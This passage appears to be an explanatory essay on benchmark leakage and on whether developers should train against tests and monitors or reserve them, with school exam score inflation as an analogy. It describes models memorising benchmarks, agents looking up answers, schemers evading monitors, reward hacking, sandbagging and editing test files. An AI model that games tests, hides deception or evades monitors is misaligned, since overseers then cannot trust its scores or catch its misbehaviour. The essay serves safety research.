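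*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found a severe case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an open model. After solving one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, the model wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, including a typo from the original. It could reproduce 96% of the benchmark this way. The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong across 20 benchmarks. The model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. (This is a harsh correction, since the model could presumably have solved some of those questions without having seen them.)

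Hidden grading rules can leak as well. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach and does not mention vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it was solving tasks normally, its output contained apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

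An agent with internet access may be able to look up a benchmark's answers during the test instead of memorising them beforehand. *Glasseek* (2026) describes search agents that do this, sometimes finding the answers in copies of the dataset or in records of earlier agents' attempts.

A test can also lose its value without leaking, if it is too similar to the training signal. If the date model's held-out tests contained the same mistake about 29 February 1900 as its training tests, the model would pass them by using the mistaken calendar, even if their file stayed secret.

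Developers may also train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without using the benchmark itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models' results on 89 DeepSWE tasks with their results on modified versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, but drops this large suggest that the original scores partly reflected familiarity with the benchmark.

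### Which remedy for which leak?

Cruz and Aji propose an exam that models take once. Organisers collect the tasks in secret and publish a hash of them, a short fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the tasks haven't changed. Developers submit a fixed version of their model before they know what types of task to expect. The organisers run every model under the same conditions, then release the tasks and the scoring code.

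This prevents both contamination and selection, because no model can have trained on the tasks and no developer can submit the best of many tries. It is expensive, though, and once released, the exam is just another public benchmark. If a company runs its own model for the organisers instead of handing it over, its servers receive the questions during the exam, so the organisers have to trust the company not to use them.

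Writing fresh questions for an existing type of test is easier. Cruz and Aji cite GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems modelled on an older benchmark, on which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* tests models on a geopolitical crisis that began after all their training data ended. Fresh questions protect against memorised answers, but they may differ in difficulty from the old ones, which makes it harder to compare models over time. Giving old and new models the same fresh questions avoids this.

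Coarse feedback, as in the Ladder, takes almost no extra work and slows adaptive reuse. It doesn't help when a model has already memorised the answers, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge for their own experiment. A stricter version is a second test that nobody consults until the end. *MLE-bench* (2024) enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions and compares them with the private leaderboards, because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

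The specification still has to state what the task requires, as with hidden tests in a reward. *Relic* (2026) gives the example of a specification that lists two file formats and a hidden test that also requires a third. Failing that test shows only that the model didn't meet an unstated requirement.

With a fixed budget of looks, a developer can say in advance how long a test will last. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that no score is inflated by more than 5 points. By Gallego's formula, a test of 10,000 questions can supply 66 yes/no answers, and a test of 1,000 questions only one. These are worst-case figures, and the record on Kaggle suggests that tests usually last much longer. The budget can also last longer if most of the answers are "no improvement". Bertran and colleagues' 50 submissions, with at most 7 improvements, conveyed less than half of the 50 bits that 50 yes/no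 answers can convey. A developer who has used up the budget can still run the test, but needs new questions to get the same guarantee.

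## Should a good measure guide the learner or test it?

Suppose a developer has a detector that catches most models that deceive their users. The developer could lower the reward whenever the detector flags deception, and hope that this trains the deception away. Or the developer could keep the detector out of training and run it once at the end, to decide whether to release the model. Training against the detector may make the model more honest, but the model may instead learn kinds of deception that the detector misses, and a clean result would then mean little. Saving the detector for the final test keeps it informative but does nothing to improve the model.

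### Throwing away the failures

Here, a model is aligned if it tries to do what its developers want, and misaligned otherwise. Suppose one in ten of a developer's training methods produces an aligned model. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights would let a misaligned model pass the test without becoming aligned.

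The developer could pick a method at random, train a model without using the test, discard the model if it fails the test, and repeat with another method until a model passes. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 would pass. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. Since 180 models in 1,000 pass, finding one takes about 5.6 training runs on average.

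Alternatively, the developer could penalise the model during training for failing the test. Training would then probably make the small change that lets a misaligned model pass. Nearly every model would pass, and about 10% would be aligned, the same as with no test.

Discarding and training both favour models that pass, but only training changes the models. Discarding lets through only the 90 misaligned models that would have passed anyway, whereas training can also turn the other 810 into models that pass.

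Suppose a developer tests trained date-checking models on a single date, 29 February 1900. If a model that never trained on this date rejects it, the model has probably learned the rule for century years and will probably reject 29 February 2100 too. If the developer instead trains a model on this date, it may learn a special case that rejects only that date.

The 50% figure applies when the developer picks each new method without looking at why the last model failed. If the developer adjusts each run to fix the previous failure, it is reusing the test adaptively, and the test gradually becomes less reliable.

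Discarding also can't make up for a poor test. The general rule is

odds after passing = likelihood ratio × odds before

where the odds are the number of aligned models for each misaligned one, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more often aligned models pass. In the example, the ratio is 9 and the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they pass just twice as often as the others, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

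Several weak tests could be as good as one strong test if their mistakes were independent. Seven such tests, each with a ratio of 2, would raise that 2% to 56%. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned models pass it 45% of the time, the developer would need about 118 runs to find a model that passes all seven.

### When training on the measure wins

In the example so far, training on the test has left the share of aligned models at 10%. It might raise that share, particularly early in training, when a model may not yet be capable enough to fake a pass. Training on a measure can therefore lower its likelihood ratio while raising the prior odds of alignment, which the ratio multiplies. If training raised the share of aligned models to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would have a 60% chance of an aligned model after one run, which is better than a 50%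 chance after 5.6 runs.

The test may also keep some of its value. If the likelihood ratio fell only from 9 to 3, training would have to raise the share of aligned models to just 25% to match discarding.

In bad cases, training makes misaligned models more likely to pass a test than aligned ones. Suppose the developer asks a model to list its own mistakes and counts a short list as a pass. A mostly honest model will still admit to a few small errors, while a deceptive one can learn to admit to none. Discarding the models that fail would then remove the better ones.

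Discarding failed models is also expensive. If the developer can afford only three runs, there is a 55% chance that all three models fail. The developer would then have to give up or release a failed model, which has only about a 1.2% chance of being aligned.

The arithmetic for discarding also treats the runs as independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. A developer's methods tend to be variations on the same ideas, so they are likely to work or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the methods work and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance falls to 10% if one model fails before another passes, and to 1.2% if two fail first, because each failure is evidence that none of the methods works.

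A developer who kept trying until a model passed would always end up with a passing model, but it would be aligned only in the 10% of cases where the methods work, so the testing would have achieved nothing. The developer would do better to treat the failures as a reason to look for a different kind of method. Real methods presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so discarding some failed models should help, but a pass after many failures deserves suspicion.

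### The models that the monitor misses

A measure may detect some kinds of misalignment and miss others. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses this distinction to work out when training on a monitor reduces risk. Scheming here means pursuing goals that the developers would reject while hiding this from them. Let a be the chance that training produces an aligned model, w the chance that it produces a schemer the monitor catches at least some of the time, and s the chance that it produces a schemer the monitor misses. The three add up to 1.

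Suppose that training on the monitor eliminates the detectable schemers. Their share, w, has to go somewhere, and the developer hopes that it goes to aligned models. Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers, a/s. The new share of undetectable schemers is then

new s = s / (R × a + s)

This is smaller than s only if R × a + s is greater than 1. Since a + w + s = 1, that means R × a must be greater than a + w, or

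R > 1 + w/a

If a is 0.5, w is 0.4 and s is 0.1, R has to exceed 1.8 for training to reduce the share of undetectable schemers. Suppose training favours neither aligned models nor these schemers, so R is 1. The share of aligned models rises from 50% to 83%, but the schemers' share also rises, from 10% to 17%. If R is 3, the schemers' share falls to about 6%.

The condition compares training on the monitor with leaving the model unchanged and continuing to watch it. That makes sense if a schemer that the monitor can catch is much less dangerous than one that it can't. But the developer might instead discard any model that the monitor flags. A reader of *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* noted that restarting training after each detection removes the detectable schemers and leaves the ratio of the other two groups unchanged, provided the runs are independent, so this also gives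 83% and 17%. Training is therefore better than discarding whenever R is above 1, even if it isn't better than continuing to watch.

The earlier example fits this scheme if we ignore the few aligned models that fail the test. In that example, a is 0.1, w is 0.81 and s is 0.09. Training on the easily gamed test made all the detectable cases undetectable, so R is 0.1. In the optimistic version, where training raised the share of aligned models to 60%, R is about 1.35. That is enough to beat discarding but far below the 9.1 needed to beat watching, because undetected misaligned models rise from 9% to 40% of the total.

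*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives an example in which the monitor flags 60% of a model's saved versions, and the developer assumes that fewer than 10% are undetectable schemers. That leaves at least 30% aligned, so an R of 3 is enough. The post advises against training in this case because there is little evidence that it would generalise that well.

The condition also implies that the more often the monitor finds scheming, the more cautious the developer should be about training on it. More examples give the model more detail about what the monitor can detect, even though they should also make scheming easier to train away. Training on the examples may well work if they all come from one saved version of the model, but if many versions scheme, it is more likely that some of them will learn to hide it.

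There are exceptions in both directions. A developer might leave detectable schemers alone to study them, or to convince others that the risk is real. A developer about to hand over important work to a model may be unable to tolerate even detectable schemers, and might accept a higher risk of undetectable ones for a better chance of alignment.

A developer can estimate w by running the monitor, but it can't observe s, and it can't measure R without some other way to tell aligned models from undetectable schemers. The post suggests training on some monitors and using others to evaluate the result. A critic in the comments doubts that developers have enough independent monitors to do this, and objects that training on a monitor destroys it as a measuring device. The critic adds that companies have an incentive to declare success once the most obvious sign of trouble disappears. The post's author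 replies that it seems reasonable to train on what the monitor finds for frequent problems that each do little harm, such as a model deliberately underperforming.

### Should anyone train on a detector?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on what they find when they use some technique to study that method. His reason is that they need the technique to discover when the model is misbehaving.

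Mowshowitz thinks even this rule is hard to follow, because a developer can let a monitor's findings influence training without including them in the reward. For example, the developer might use a monitor to find tasks on which the model cheats, then fix those tasks. The remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the monitor misses. The OpenAI researchers who trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning also raised this possibility, but had found no evidence that it happens.

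The results of their main experiment were more mixed than the rule suggests. Mowshowitz reports that a small amount of training against the monitor made the model more capable without increasing reward hacking, and that the model learned to fool the monitor only later. In the condition above, R may start above 1 and fall as training continues. That doesn't help much unless the developer knows when to stop, and they can't learn this from the monitor used in training.

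Neel Nanda's *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* defends research on training with detectors that read a model's internal activity. Developers might use such detectors to express goals that are hard to specify from behaviour alone, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not only because the model knows someone is watching. Nanda also questions why outputs should be exempt from the ban. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and whether internal activity is a worse one than outputs has to be tested by experiment.

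Nanda expects the danger to depend on what else the model could learn. If the model can only do well on a task by defeating the detector, training will push it strongly to do so. If it can do about as well by behaving as intended, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn.

Whether the developer retrains the detector during training also matters. If a probe, the simple classifier described earlier, stays fixed, the model may learn to evade it, but the developer can probably train a new one afterwards that works. If the developer instead retrains the probe every 100 steps, the model has to keep evading new probes and may end up with internal activity that no probe can read. Nanda acknowledges that retraining would probably also make the technique more effective.

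In the comments, Nanda compares probes with reward models and notes that using reward models has done no obvious damage to the study of models' internals. The comparison is loose because a reward model, which computes a score from a language model's final layer, normally uses its own internal activity and not the learner's.

The most important objection in the comments to Nanda's post is that developers may run out of things to check. If they train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still check its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity and the warning signs disappear, they may have nothing left to check. The critic also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes hiding, when companies should have to show that it doesn't.

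Nanda replies that "internal activity" covers many kinds of evidence. More complex probes might still work if simple ones stop working, and a model that hides one concept may leave others readable. It is also unclear how useful these tools are as a final test, since Nanda doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector. This weakens the case for reserving them for testing, and also for training on them, because a detector too unreliable to test a model is unlikely to guide it well.

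A developer can also train on some measures and reserve others for testing. Suppose it has two tests like the one in the first example, with independent errors. If it reserves both, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, but finding one takes about 11 runs. If it trains on one test and this raises the share of aligned models to 30%, a model that passes the other has a 79% chance of being aligned, but finding one takes only about three runs, so this might well be the better choice.

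The calculation no longer holds if the two tests share weaknesses. Suppose learning to evade the first test also makes a model better at evading the second, so that 60% of misaligned models pass the second test instead of 10%. A model that passes then has only a 39% chance of being aligned. The developer therefore needs a reserved measure that fails in different cases from the measures used in training. A second language model that reads the same reasoning with a slightly different prompt probably doesn't qualify.

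The developer also doesn't have to penalize the model for flagged attempts. If a monitor flags a model for editing its test file, the developer can make the file read-only, which removes the reward for this cheat even in attempts the monitor would have missed. If the developer only dropped the flagged attempts from training, the cheats that the monitor missed would still be rewarded.

### Exams with and without stakes

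Schools have faced this trade-off for decades. A state that rewards or punishes schools for their exam results uses the exam to guide them. Researchers can find out how much pupils have really learned by comparing those results with results from an audit test, which covers similar material but has little or no effect on anyone's pay or prospects.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues made this comparison in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). Texas pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. The audit was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes.

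Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as the national improvement. The gap between black and white pupils shrank quickly on the TAAS but grew slightly on the NAEP.

Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on the NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, considerably more than nationally. But here too, TAAS scores rose more than NAEP scores.

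Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken the TAAS. Pupils who did well on the TAAS in mathematics also tended to do well on a different mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between the schools' averages on the two tests was 0.02, while school averages on the non-TAAS tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. One would expect this pattern if schools differed greatly in how much they prepared pupils for the TAAS in particular, since such preparation raises scores across a whole school. However, the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from them.

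Texas published the questions after each exam, and the next year's questions were very similar. Teachers could therefore learn what the exam tested by reading old questions, rather than having to work it out from their pupils' marks, as a learner does from its rewards.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that larger gains on the TAAS are no surprise, because the TAAS follows the Texas curriculum and the NAEP is more general. This probably explains part of the difference. Klein and colleagues concede that the two tests need not agree exactly, but ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas. The curriculum also doesn't readily explain why the gap between black and white pupils moved in opposite directions on the two tests. This might have happened because some pupils had reached the top of the TAAS scale and could not score higher.

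Something similar happened in Kentucky with its accountability test, KIRIS. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject, with the largest in reading and mathematics. But teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

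Koretz and Barron's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998) examined how much of the improvement was real. One of its methods relied on KIRIS's reuse of some questions. If a school's gains came from learning mathematics, its pupils should do as well on new questions as on reused ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, new questions were modestly harder, relative to reused ones, for pupils at schools with large gains. Reading showed no such pattern. The new questions resembled the old ones, so this method probably understates the problem.

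As in Texas, some of Kentucky's gains were real. The state had left more pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 NAEP reading test, which cast doubt on its improvement since 1994. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher corrected for this using the state test results of similar pupils and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

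*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a more recent nationwide comparison, finds that state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. At that rate, the difference over four years would be 0.1, compared with at least 0.18 for fourth-grade reading in Texas in the 1990s.

The same work shows that roughly half of the variation in states' two-year trends on the audit test, the NAEP, is noise, because the NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, subject and grade. State tests cover nearly everyone, so after correcting for their bias, Reardon and colleagues can in some cases estimate the true NAEP trend more accurately from state results than from the NAEP results themselves. They needed the NAEP to estimate that bias. A measure that guides behaviour can therefore still contain useful information, provided that a separate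 measure exists to correct it.

### Hiding the audit inside the exam

Separate audit tests are also infrequent, and pupils may not try hard on them when nothing depends on the result. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) therefore propose putting audit questions in the exam itself. These questions cover the same skills as the rest of the exam, or skills it should have covered, but avoid its predictable patterns.

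A guide to the Massachusetts exam advised pupils to memorise the 3-4-5 and 5-12-13 triangles, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers. An audit question could instead require the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 4 and 7. Pupils who had memorised the two triangles without learning the theorem could not work out the answer, √65. If a school's results improve on the usual questions but not on the audit questions, its gains are probably inflated.

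It is hard to decide when to add the audit questions. If the designers include them from the first year, researchers can measure how hard they are before any coaching begins. But teachers can see them too, and the designers don't yet know which patterns the coaching will exploit. If the designers wait a few years, they can study the preparation guides and take teachers by surprise. But they then have no baseline, so they can't tell whether pupils struggle with the new questions because they were coached on the old ones or because the new questions are harder. They can still check whether the gap between scores on the two kinds of question is largest in the schools where scores have risen fastest.

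Koretz and Béguin considered making the entire exam unpredictable instead, but thought this impractical because it would need too many new questions and make it hard to compare one year with the next. They also foresaw a political obstacle to an audit, since everyone in the system benefits from rising scores and an audit can only leave the gains as they are or reduce them. An independent party would probably have to insist on it.

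Using audit questions to detect score inflation seems to work. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three trials with mathematics exams in which researchers had already documented inflation. The audit questions revealed it in many of the comparisons, even though conditions made it hard to detect. But Koretz wrote in 2020, as quoted in Nonpartisan Education Review, that such proposals had not affected practice.

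A developer can do the same with a model. The hidden tests in Zhou and Tao's experiment served as audit questions. The model wrote one program for both the visible and hidden tests, so it could not try harder on some than on others, and the hidden results never influenced an update. This separation is harder for schools, because teachers may start preparing for an audit once they know it exists.

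### Choosing what to reserve

A developer can use some measures for both training and testing without a trade-off. For example, if a grader keeps drawing new dates, the date model can satisfy it only by writing a correct function. The trade-off arises when a model can score well without doing what the developer wants, and it gets worse as scoring well this way becomes easier.

For those measures, the developer should ask how else it would find out about a failure. Many people will notice if a model writes clumsy code, so the developer loses little by training on a detector for it. A model's plan to deceive its developers may show only in its chain of thought, and a developer that trains on a monitor of that reasoning may have nothing comparable to replace the monitor.

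A measure that is easy to rebuild is also safer to use in training. A developer can write new exam questions of a familiar type in a few days, and can perhaps train a new probe if the old one was held fixed. But the developer has to check that the rebuilt measure still works on the trained model before relying on it. According to Chapter 16 of *Educational Measurement* (fifth edition, 2026), evidence that a test is valid when little depends on it is not enough to justify using it to hold schools accountable. Likewise, a monitor that caught 90% of cheating before training may not catch 90% in a model trained against it.

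Reserving a measure for testing is worthwhile only if the developer will act on the result. A company that can afford only one training run, and will release the model whatever the result, gains little from keeping the test out of training. It might as well use the test to guide training and accept that it won't know how well the training worked. A company that is prepared to discard a model has much more reason to hold back its best detectors.

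If the answers are unclear, it is safer to reserve the measure for testing at first, because the developer can always start training on it later. But once a model has been trained on the measure, the only sure way to restore its value as a test of that model is to go back to a version saved before the training began.
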